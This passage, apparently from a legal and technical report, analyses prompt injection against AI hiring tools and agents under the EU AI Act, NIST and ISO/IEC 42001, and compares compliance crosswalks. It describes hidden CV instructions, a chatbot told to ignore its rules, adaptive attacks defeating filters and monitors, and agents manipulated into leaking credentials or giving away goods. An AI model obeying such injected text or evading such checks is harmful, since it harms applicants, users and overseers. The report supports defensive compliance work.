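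"Unauthorised" is harder to interpret. It could describe someone with no right to access the system, or someone who has access but no right to manipulate the result. The first, narrower reading fits badly with the rest of the paragraph, which also covers "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". People who send such inputs usually have permission to send inputs. If that permission excluded them, the paragraph would cover adversarial examples mainly when the attacker had first broken in.

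Article 9 is a possible fallback because it requires providers to evaluate risks under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". This concept relies on the system's intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. That definition largely answers the objection in White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) that the concept doesn't explain whose intention counts. A more serious limit is that misuse covers only uses of the system, and many attackers never use it.

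### Four possible attackers

Suppose the hiring tool also reads the portfolio pages that applicants link to, and a stranger has planted an instruction in the comments on one of them. The stranger has no relationship with the provider or the employer and no permission to influence the ranking, so the phrase "unauthorised third parties" covers this attack on either reading. Article 15(5) concerns attempts to alter a system's outputs, and planting an instruction for any AI system that reads the page is such an attempt, even if the tool fetched the page itself and the stranger may not know the tool exists. The misuse provision adds little, because the stranger isn't using the tool and the employer is using it as intended. The provider should treat this as a risk of intended use under Article 9(2)(a).

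Article 15(5) probably covers a **job applicant** who hides instructions to the employer's software in a CV. The applicant is neither provider nor deployer, and an invitation to submit a CV is not permission to give the software secret instructions. Against this, the employer asked for the document, and applicants may normally write their CVs as they like. Recital 76 refers to "malicious" third parties, which hardly describes someone who copied a trick from a video to get an interview, but a recital cannot narrow the wording of an article.

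An employer's application terms could ban hidden text, which would remove some doubt about whether Article 15(5) covers applicants. But the provider's duty can hardly depend on those terms, since the provider designs the tool before it knows what each employer's terms will be. If Article 15(5) did exclude applicants, Article 9 would still cover the attack, but as a risk of intended use rather than misuse.

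Most customer service chatbots are not high-risk, so Articles 9 and 15 of the EU AI Act do not apply to them. A bank's chatbot that assesses whether people qualify for a loan is high-risk, because Annex III covers creditworthiness. A customer who tells that chatbot to ignore its rules and treat an invented income as verified probably counts as an attacker under Article 15. Gardhouse and colleagues read the article as covering deliberate attempts by "users or third parties" to get around a system's safeguards, and Nolte and colleagues treat jailbreaks as a cybersecurity matter. The draft standard prEN 18282 also defines direct prompt injection, which suggests that the person typing can be a relevant attacker.

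The argument against coverage is that the bank invited the customer to type, and that the phrase "users or third parties" implies that users are not third parties. If that argument succeeds, the misuse provision does cover this case, because the customer is using the chatbot contrary to its intended purpose in a way that any provider should foresee. Article 15(4) may also apply, since it covers errors arising from a system's "interaction with natural persons". A provider that avoided paragraph 5 could therefore face the stricter standard in paragraph 4, although Nolte and colleagues would reserve that paragraph for problems nobody intends.

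A recruiter who works for the deployer and wants a friend to get the job could move the friend up the hiring tool's list of candidates. That exploits no vulnerability, because Article 14 requires that people be able to override the tool. A recruiter who finds an unprotected settings page and rewrites the scoring instruction does exploit one. From the provider's point of view, this recruiter is a third party, and permission to use the tool doesn't include permission to rig it. But the deployer acts through its staff, and the provider cannot see what each employee is authorised to do.

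This is the most doubtful of the four cases. The misuse provision covers much of it, because dishonest use by staff is foreseeable. But Article 9(3) limits the provider's duty to what it can reasonably achieve through design or technical information. The provider can log every change to the scoring instruction and restrict who may edit it, but supervising recruiters is the employer's job.

### Duties of the provider and the employer

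Under Article 16, the provider must ensure that the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 9 and 15. Article 14(4) also requires the provider to design the tool so that the people overseeing it can, as appropriate, detect anomalies, remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on its output, and stop it. A recruiter cannot detect an anomaly in text that the screen does not show. The provider could meet the requirement on anomalies by displaying the extracted text beside the page and highlighting any difference. Human oversight is therefore a further reason for a runtime control, whoever the attacker is.

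The employer's duties are in Article 26.

| Paragraph | What the employer must do | In the hiring system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take technical and organisational measures to follow the instructions for use | If the instructions require it, recruiters check the highlighted text before they approve a shortlist |
| 2 | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | A trained recruiter can hold back a suspicious ranking |
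| 4 | Ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls them | The employer chooses which file types the portal accepts, but not what applicants write |
| 5 | Monitor the system on the basis of the instructions and inform the provider where relevant | Recruiters report strange rankings to the software company |
| 6 | Keep the logs it controls for an appropriate period, normally at least six months | The employer can later trace which CV caused a ranking |

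Paragraph 5 also requires the employer to suspend the tool and inform the provider or distributor and the authority if the employer has reason to think that using it according to its instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights of the kind described in Article 79. One manipulated CV would probably not be enough, but evidence that hidden instructions regularly displace honest applicants might be. If the employer identifies a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

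Gardhouse and colleagues consider these duties too light, arguing that providers must specify oversight measures but deployers do not have to implement them. This seems too strong, because Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe the oversight measures, and Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow the instructions. Article 26(3) also leaves deployers free to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which implies that they will implement them. But the criticism does show how much depends on the instructions. If they mention hidden text only as a general limitation, the employer has little to follow.

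The provider cannot solve the problem by writing longer instructions, because Article 9(5) puts safer design first. Article 26 fills one gap, as Nolte and colleagues' reading suggests. Article 15(5) lists only technical solutions for providers, but Article 26 requires deployers to take organisational measures too.

Heuking's *When AI Is Hijacked* (2026), a law firm's briefing on prompt injection, advises companies that use AI agents to limit permissions, isolate outside content and have a person confirm sensitive actions. It warns that companies without adequate safeguards risk civil liability for organisational negligence or breach of contract, as well as fines under the Act. An employer could therefore have reason to do more than Article 26 requires, particularly if the tool handles confidential personnel files.

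### How an employer becomes a provider

Under Article 25(1), a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party takes on all the provider's obligations in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market. A recruitment agency that sells the hiring tool under its own brand would be an example, although a contract may allocate the obligations differently.
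- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk. An employer might replace the language model with a cheaper one that follows hidden instructions more readily, a change the provider's conformity assessment did not foresee.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. This could happen if an employer set up a general-purpose assistant to rank CVs.

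The third situation is the easiest to overlook because the employer can be in it without writing any software. The employer would have to do the risk management, testing and documentation that the Act requires of a provider, even though it may think of itself as only a customer.

The amended Article 25(2), as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, then requires the original provider to supply sufficient technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing and validation. The information on failure modes may be the most useful to an employer worried about prompt injection. But the original provider does not have to do any of this if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

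Gardhouse and colleagues note that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a disclaimer alone will not keep a general-purpose system out of the high-risk category if the provider's other materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. A provider is in a stronger position if it consistently excludes such uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. An employer that ignored the exclusion would have all the duties of a provider but no right to the information needed to fulfil them.

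### What a model supplier must pass on

The company that builds the hiring tool on someone else's language model is already the tool's provider. Article 25(4) requires the provider and the model's supplier to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. It does not list minimum contents for the agreement. A careful provider would ask for the results of prompt injection tests, access to repeat them, and notice before the supplier changes the model.

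Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. This exception could be awkward for a company that downloads an open model, since its only agreement with the developer may be a standard licence.

Article 53 separately requires suppliers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. Gardhouse and colleagues find this duty underspecified. A supplier could report good general performance with a few broad caveats, and the company building on the model would have few procedural ways to demand more. A statement that the model "may be vulnerable to manipulated inputs" would be true, but it would not tell the hiring tool's provider whether hidden instructions succeed once in a thousand attempts or once in three.

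*Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification among the Commission's plans for 2026. Neither set appears to have come out by early December.

### The separate regime for the most capable models

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable models, whose effects could spread widely through the EU. It binds the company that supplies the model, not a company that uses it to build a hiring tool. Suppliers must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The high-risk rules are not yet enforceable, but these obligations have been since 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models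 become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how suppliers can meet Article 55. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories to the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Meta. Under Article 55(2), suppliers can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but only following harmonised standards creates a presumption of conformity. Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the code creates one too, which goes slightly further than the Act.

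The chapter deals with resistance to misuse separately from theft of the model.

| Part of the chapter | Measures | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments 2 and 3 | Identify systemic risks and evaluate the model, including when it is connected to tools | Misuse and loss of control |
| Commitment 5 | Change the model's training, filter content, restrict access and release the model in stages | Misuse, including through adversarial inputs |
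| Commitment 6 and Appendix 4 | Control access, encrypt data, guard against insiders and run simulated attacks | Theft or unauthorised copying of the model |
| Commitment 8 | Assign responsibility for risks within the company and provide resources | All systemic risks |

The distinction is less clear in the Act, where Recital 115 discusses both the circumvention of safety measures and model theft under cybersecurity. The two are also connected, because someone who steals a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can run it without the supplier's filters. But encrypting the parameters does not stop the model from following an instruction in a CV.

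Under Commitment 8, the supplier must allocate four responsibilities within the company: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a detailed checklist. A supplier that follows it should at least know which manager is responsible when a new jailbreak gets past the filters.

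Even full compliance with the code may do little to protect the hiring tool. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A false ranking of one applicant doesn't fall under any of them. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't necessarily help either, because "rank me first" isn't a dangerous request. The model's supplier could therefore satisfy Article 55 while the company that built the tool failed to satisfy Article 15.

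### Systems that read outside content and act through tools

An attack on the hiring tool described so far can only change a score. Suppose a newer version opens applicants' portfolio pages, searches personnel files, schedules interviews and sends rejections. An instruction on a portfolio page could make the tool email other applicants' CVs to a stranger. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a similar case, in which hidden instructions on a website led Google's Antigravity agent to steal a user's credentials and code.

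An attack need not contain hidden text. Gardhouse and colleagues also describe an experiment at the *Wall Street Journal* in which an AI agent running a vending machine lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. They report that users could easily manipulate the agent's decisions, both in this experiment and in an earlier trial at Anthropic's office. The agent was supposed to serve these users, so a rule that excluded authorised users would miss this kind of attack.

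Gardhouse and colleagues find parts of the EU framework adequate in principle. They consider Article 15 broad enough to address many forms of manipulation. They also approve of the code's requirement to test models as part of larger systems, and regard restricted access and staged release as somewhat promising. Their main criticisms concern what happens after release:

- **The list of attacks.** Article 15(5) focuses on tampering with data, models or inputs, and not on plans that an agent carries out over time.
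- **Safeguards for single requests.** Filters and refusals work best against one harmful message, but an agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each look innocent.
- **The deployer's role.** Deployers decide which tools and permissions an agent has, yet the Act demands relatively little of them.
- **Human oversight.** Article 14 assumes that people can follow what an agent is doing and stop or reverse it in time.
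- **Tool makers.** Companies that supply an agent's tools may be neither model providers nor system providers, so the Act relies mainly on contracts to involve them.

The criticism of Article 15(5)'s list of attacks is least convincing for prompt injection, which the article covers without naming it. The criticism is stronger for an agent that someone steers gradually through many harmless-looking messages, because it may be impossible to recognise any single message as an attack.

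How strong the objection to human oversight is depends on the agent's design. Nobody can recall a sent email containing a stranger's CV, so a person may press the stop button too late. But the provider could hold every outgoing email until a recruiter approved it, or remove the agent's access to personnel files. These limits would make the agent slower and less useful, which Gardhouse and colleagues recognise as a drawback of oversight. That drawback seems acceptable for a hiring tool, since few employers need to reject applicants within seconds.

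It is harder to say what tool makers must do. If a hiring agent uses another company's calendar service, and a flaw in that service lets outsiders insert instructions into meeting invitations, the agent's provider is still responsible for its own system. Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider and the calendar company, but not if the calendar tool is free and open-source. The provider then has to treat everything the tool returns as untrusted text.

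Many agents also fall outside Articles 9 and 15 because they are not high-risk. A coding agent such as Antigravity would not normally count as high-risk, although stolen credentials can do more damage than a false ranking.

### Responsibility under NIST and ISO/IEC 42001

The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 can cover all four attackers above, because neither depends on whether the attacker is an unauthorised third party. However, neither assigns fixed legal duties to providers and deployers. NIST's GOVERN 2.1 calls for clear, documented roles within an organisation, GOVERN 6.1 for policies on third-party risks, and MANAGE 3.1 for regular monitoring of third-party resources, but none of these provisions specifies which company should check for hidden text.

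ISO/IEC 42001 goes a little further. It has a control on suppliers, and control A.10.2 also requires an organisation to allocate responsibilities among itself, its partners, suppliers, customers and other third parties. Control A.9.4 requires organisations to use an AI system according to its intended uses and accompanying documentation, much as Article 26(1) does. But an organisation can exclude either control if it gives a reason, and a certificate held by the software company places no obligation on the employer. If the two want to divide the work clearly outside the AI Act, they have to do so in their contract.

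## What tests of the defences show

Researchers and AI companies tested many runtime controls in 2025 and 2026, and the same control often did well in one test and badly in another. Much of the difference comes from how hard the attacker tried.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

In a static test, researchers run a fixed set of known attacks against a defence. In an adaptive test, the attackers know how the defence works, or learn from its responses, and keep changing their attacks until one succeeds.

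*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with adaptive attacks. The attacks came from automated search, language models trained to write attacks, and an online competition with more than 500 participants. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The table shows some of the results for prompt injection.

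| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted content | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PromptGuard | Uses a separate classifier to flag suspicious text | Above 90% |
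| PIGuard | Uses a separate classifier to flag suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares the actions it takes | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the defence |

Static attacks from the same benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. A provider that ran only the static test could therefore truthfully report that its defence stopped 99% of attacks.

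Unlike a job applicant, the attackers had plenty of computing power, and when they attacked classifiers, their search program received each classifier's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, not how much effort it would take. Their results refute the claim that these defences stop determined attackers, but they don't show how many applicants would get a manipulated CV past a filter on their only attempt.

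Mistakes in a test can also make a system look worse than it is. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) re-examined a reported attack success rate of 62.8% against a small Llama model. With a corrected set-up, the rate fell to 0%, even though the model had read the injected text in 41 of 43 attacks. The earlier figure came largely from faulty scoring and from attacks that never reached the model. Anyone relying on a success rate therefore needs logs showing that the attacks reached the model.

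Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that large collections of test attacks can consist of one attack repeated many times, and that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. If the provider of the hiring tool ran 149 test attacks that all reworded one sentence, they would be much weaker evidence than 149 independent attacks.

### Filters and false alarms

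A filter can fail by missing an attack or by flagging a legitimate input. When attacks are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber correct detections.

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 CVs are malicious, which is close to the share with hidden instructions in the hireEZ collection. The filter detects 95% of the malicious CVs and raises a false alarm on 1% of the honest ones:

- real attacks flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
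- honest CVs flagged: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9
- share of flags that are right: 9.5 / 109.4 = about 9%

The filter flags about 109 of the 10,000 CVs, and fewer than 10 of those flagged are malicious. Its vendor could still advertise it as 99% accurate, because it classifies about 9,900 CVs correctly, but a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

Automatically rejecting every flagged CV would turn away about 100 honest applicants to catch nine or ten dishonest ones. Having recruiters check the flagged CVs would be much better. At three minutes each, this would take about five and a half hours, which is reasonable for 10,000 applications. The software could also remove the suspicious text and score the rest of the CV, so a false alarm would usually do little harm.

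Reducing false alarms would help more than catching the last few attacks. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would catch an average of 0.5 more CVs containing an attack, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.2% would spare about 80 honest applicants from being wrongly flagged.

Zhang and colleagues measured these errors on real CVs. They gave three general-purpose detectors 10,000 CVs, of which 100 contained hidden text.

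| Detector | Malicious CVs caught, out of 100 | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 87 | 0.9% |
| PromptArmor | 7 | 58.3% |
| PromptGuard | 5 | 45.5% |

DataSentinel caught most of the malicious CVs only because it flagged more than 9,000 of the 10,000 CVs. The other two missed nearly all the malicious ones, largely because they look for instructions. Most applicants had instead hidden lists of skills or experience, which as plain text look like any other part of a CV.

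The two detectors at hireEZ, which look for hidden text regardless of what it says, were more precise. About 93% of the flags from one were correct, and about 86% from the other. The first compares images of the pages with the extracted text, which takes about 25 seconds and costs 1.3 cents per CV. The second mostly uses fixed rules, takes 1.35 seconds and costs a hundredth of a cent. Its false alarms included decorative lettering and fragments of watermarks, but the figures imply that it wrongly flagged only about 0.2% of honest CVs.

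The comparison favours hireEZ's approach, because both of its detectors had already flagged the 100 malicious CVs used. But it is still convincing evidence that a detector designed for CVs can be cheap and fairly precise, whereas a general prompt injection filter may be almost useless in a hiring tool.

Nasr and colleagues also see some value in filters, which are easy to install and can block unsophisticated attacks. But they found that many successful attacks looked harmless out of context, so a filter strict enough to catch them would flag much more legitimate text.

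### Repeated attempts

If a filter misses 5% of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 64% for 20 attempts and 92% for 50. A low miss rate can therefore be inadequate for a system that receives many attacks, although the assumption of independence is unrealistic.

Some systems are harder to attack than others. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of success per attempt against half of all systems and no chance against the rest. The average success rate is 5% per attempt, but the chance of at least one success against a randomly chosen system is about 44% after 20 attempts and cannot exceed 50%, however many attempts are made.

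Tests of language models show a similar pattern. In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, a strong attack got past Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt were independent, the rate would be about 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100. Assuming independence therefore gives a fairly accurate estimate for ten attempts but one that is much too high for 100.

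Attackers also copy each other. If 20 applicants use the same hidden sentence, a filter that always gives the same answer will catch all of them or none. With a 5% miss rate, there is then a 5% chance that all 20 get through, instead of a 64% chance that at least one does. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts.

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) give evidence of this kind of copying, drawn from a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. One template, with only minor changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models.

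Participants knew exactly which action they had to trigger and could read the conversation up to that point. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn with the agent. For a hiring tool, template reuse probably matters more than the average rate, because applicants can share a sentence that works.

### Separating instructions from data

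In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested how well marking a CV as untrusted data stops language models from following instructions embedded in it. They used four models and synthetic CVs for 14 jobs, placed instructions at the top, middle or end of a CV, and compared several ways of presenting the text to the model. In their summary, the share of embedded instructions that succeeded fell from about 96% to below 6%.

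The results varied by model. For GPT-OSS-120B, a plain warning alone stopped every attack in the test. Nemotron-3-Ultra kept following embedded instructions even when the researchers combined the warning with a mark between all the words of the CV. A provider therefore has to test the control with the model it uses.

Roy and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the defence. Their marking technique is a form of Spotlighting, which Nasr and colleagues bypassed more than 95% of the time. Marking can stop most applicants who copy a familiar sentence, but it should not be the only defence against someone willing to experiment. Roy and colleagues also leave open whether marking changes the scores of honest applicants.

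The same study covered dishonest insiders. The models complied 65% of the time when a user without the necessary permission asked them to waive a job requirement and shortlist a candidate. The rate fell to 6% when the prompt set out who could change the rules, and to about 1% when it also marked the user's text. Three of the four models still granted every exception requested by an authorised administrator.

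*ResumeShield* reports an even better result for separation, but on weaker evidence. In a test with 104 synthetic documents, a set of filters let 16.7% of attacks succeed, while separating the CV from the instructions stopped them all. However, the test used a simulated model that follows instructions only outside the marked section, so separation could hardly fail. Real models such as Nemotron-3-Ultra do sometimes follow instructions in marked text.

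The filters in that test raised no false alarms, but even if all 104 documents had been honest, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 3%. The more useful finding is that every attack the detector missed was in visible text, which a recruiter who opened the CV could read.

Separation also does little against hidden lists of skills or invented experience, because a model can ignore every instruction in a CV and still treat a hidden claim of ten years' experience as true.

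### Restricting what the model can do

Permission limits work even if an attacker has already manipulated the model, because a separate program blocks any action that the rules do not allow.

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested one such system, Progent, with a small open model. The agent carried out banking, messaging and office tasks, and they repeated the whole test three times.

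| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent prevented most of the attacks, but it made the agent much less useful and required about 15 times as many language model calls per task. In the messaging tasks, the completion rate fell from 47.5% to 20.8%. An employer might accept these drawbacks for an agent with access to confidential files, but probably not for one that only schedules interviews.

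The low success rate of the adaptive attack is weaker evidence than it seems. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the wording meant to trick Progent also made the agent less likely to follow the instruction. They tried only one kind of adaptive attack, and no attack succeeded in the office tasks even without a defence. Their company, LaunchSafe, bases its own security tools on the same principle, although they describe the study as small and preliminary.

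They also summarise published results for CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich. CaMeL keeps untrusted text out of the agent's plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks that source before the agent uses a tool. It completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens. None of the injections it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL's developers found that information could still leak indirectly, for example through error messages.

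These designs protect actions but not judgements. CaMeL's stated scope excludes attacks that only change the text a model produces, for example by making a summary misleading. A false score in a hiring tool is the same kind of harm.

### Newer models

The language models themselves have become harder to manipulate. AI companies publish test results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks.

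A provider can infer little about a model's resistance to attack in one setting from tests in another. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. VentureBeat reports that the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

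According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 5's browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. In a broader test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

In OpenAI's October 2026 figures, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injection attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). About one indirect attack in 35 succeeded. The indirect figure is the relevant one for the hiring tool.

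Given these results, it is wrong to assume that the success rates above 90% from 2025 still apply to the latest models. But adaptive attacks remain more effective than fixed ones. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested jailbreaks on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. The models resisted nearly all the attacks that used fixed disguises, and most of the attacks that still worked were adaptive.

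None of these tests involved ranking CVs, so a provider that switches to a newer model still has to test its whole hiring tool.

### Monitoring and human review

David C advises developers to log enough to recognise suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls can reveal one early. This monitoring works better for agents than for the basic hiring tool, which makes no tool calls and may receive the manipulated CV only once.

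People who read only the model's final answer can easily miss an attack. In most scenarios in the competition reported by Dziemian and colleagues, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's reply also gave no sign of it. More than 8,000 attacks succeeded.

A model's explanation can be misleading in the same way. Roy and colleagues compared assessments with and without an attempted manipulation. In all 93 cases where the decision changed in the attacker's favour, the stated reasons also had new problems, such as a missing qualification described as present. New problems appeared in only 8 of the 2,098 cases where the decision stayed the same.

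A recruiter who reads only the explanation may therefore find a false ranking plausible. Comparing the explanation with the visible CV gives the recruiter a good chance of noticing the error, because the explanation refers to qualifications that the visible CV does not list. A program could make the same comparison for every shortlisted applicant.

Research on how well people supervise AI gives some reason for caution. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, followed by observations of 36 people working with a coding agent. The 12 could describe times when they had supervised the AI less carefully, but often had not noticed it happening. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more decisions to a reviewer can make a system less safe, because each decision uses up attention and tired reviewers start approving everything.

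A recruiter checking the 109 CVs that the filter flags may clear a real attack after clearing ten false alarms in a row. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes testing reviewers by planting known errors and counting how many they catch. An employer could add a few manipulated test CVs to the recruiters' queue each month. If the recruiters missed most of them, the employer would have evidence that human review was not working.

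These studies of supervision concern AI agents, not hiring. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often recruiters notice when hidden text has changed a ranking, so a provider that relies on their review would have to measure this itself.

### Which claims the evidence supports

David C's advice for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre fits these results well. It describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that outsiders can trick into using its privileges for them. According to the advice, developers should distrust any product whose vendor claims it can "stop" prompt injection, and a language model may be the wrong technology for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

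| Claim by a provider | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| "Our filter catches 95% of attacks" | The claim may be true for the attacks in the test, but it means little without the false-alarm rate and the share of real inputs that are malicious |
| "Our tool is immune to prompt injection" | No test supports this, even if every attack failed |
| "We separate CVs from instructions" | This can greatly reduce successful attacks by applicants who copy known instructions, but the effect depends on the model |
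| "The model cannot email applicants' data" | This is credible if a program outside the model blocks the action |
| "A recruiter reviews every shortlist" | This describes a procedure, and only a test with planted CVs would show whether it works |

The "appropriate" level of security that the AI Act requires cannot mean that every attack fails, because no known defence stops every attack on a model that reads free text. The evidence also counts against relying on a single filter in a tool that accepts CVs from strangers. A reasonable combination of defences would remove text that recruiters cannot see, mark the rest as data and check the model's reasons against the visible CV.

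A provider that claims to detect attacks should be able to state how many it catches and how many honest inputs it flags, at a realistic frequency of attacks. DataSentinel detected 87% of the malicious CVs but flagged too many honest ones for an employer to use it. A detector that raises few flags is not necessarily safe either, since PromptGuard raised only about 11 and missed 95 malicious CVs.

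The state of the art has changed more clearly in testing than in defence. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind co-wrote the study of the 12 defences, and Anthropic now reports success rates by number of attempts. A provider that tests its hiring tool only against a fixed list of old attacks is therefore behind established practice. It is harder to argue that every provider must adopt a design like CaMeL, because it is costly and does not protect the tool's score.

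## How compliance mappings are built and where they fail

A provider with good test results still has to connect them to the rules it wants to satisfy. Companies often do this with a compliance mapping, also called a crosswalk. This is a table of claims that a technical control, or a clause of one framework, satisfies or supports a clause of another. One row might link a filter for hidden text to Article 15(5) of the AI Act. The row is useful only if it includes the type of link and the evidence for it, and many mappings leave out both.

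### Who makes mappings

NIST hosts crosswalks for the AI RMF but wrote only a few of them. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists contributions from Singapore, Japan, Korea, the US standards body INCITS, an industry group and others. NIST staff check that each crosswalk reflects the AI RMF accurately and contains no advertising. A listing does not mean that NIST endorses the other document or that either document fully covers the other. The only listed crosswalk that covers the AI Act dates from January 2023, when the Act was still a proposal.

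Microsoft supplied the crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001, *NIST AI RMF to ISO/IEC FDIS 42001 AI Management system Crosswalk*. It goes through all 72 subcategories of the NIST framework and lists related clauses and guidance from the standard's final draft, but doesn't explain how they are related. MEASURE 2.7, on security and resilience, has seven counterparts, including roles and responsibilities, design documentation and data for development. None of these covers verification, monitoring or event logs. MANAGE 2.4, on switching a system off, is matched mainly with items on documentation and intended use. The crosswalk omits Clause 8.1, on operational control.

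A company using this crosswalk to find the ISO counterpart of a security evaluation would therefore miss the most relevant controls. The document also contains errors, such as calling item B.2.2 "Customers" in one row and "AI policy" in most others.

Vendors publish mappings too, partly to sell products. Data443's *Mapping AI Controls to NIST AI RMF and ISO 42001* links the features of a runtime control product, such as its policy engine and risk scoring, to both frameworks. Data443 offers the full table as a spreadsheet for "evidence packages and prospect deliverables", so it can be used for both audits and sales.

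Some vendors reduce a whole mapping to a percentage. The Art of Service's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 vs EU AI Act* reports 100% coverage and no gaps at the top of the page, then 45 "compliance gaps" a few lines below. The coverage figure cannot mean that a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001, which doesn't name adversarial inputs, complies with the Act.

### The relations in NIST IR 8477

NIST has a method for making such links more precise. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024, NIST IR 8477) criticizes many mappings for recording only that two concepts are related. Readers cannot tell whether the concepts are equivalent or overlap, or whether one is a prerequisite for the other. They still have to read both documents, so the mapping saves them little time.

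Before linking anything, the mapper should write down who will use the mapping and why, which types of concept it covers, its direction, and how complete it will be. The mapper then chooses a style. One style, based on set theory, has five relations:

| Relation of A to B | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Both have the same content | A: log every CV. B: keep a log of all CVs |
| Subset of | B contains everything in A and more | A: test with white text. B: test with every kind of hidden text |
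| Superset of | A contains everything in B and more | The previous example, reversed |
| Intersects with | They overlap, but each has content the other lacks | A: remove hidden text and log it. B: log it and keep the log |
| No relationship | They share nothing | A: remove hidden text. B: publish an annual report |

The relation also depends on what the mapper compares. Scarfone and colleagues cite two nearly identical outcomes from NIST's cybersecurity and privacy frameworks, one about "users" and the other about "individuals". The outcomes intersect when compared word for word, but they are equal when compared by meaning if the two words mean the same thing in their documents. Mappers can also compare the results of carrying out the two outcomes. A row marked "equal" is therefore incomplete unless it gives the basis of comparison.

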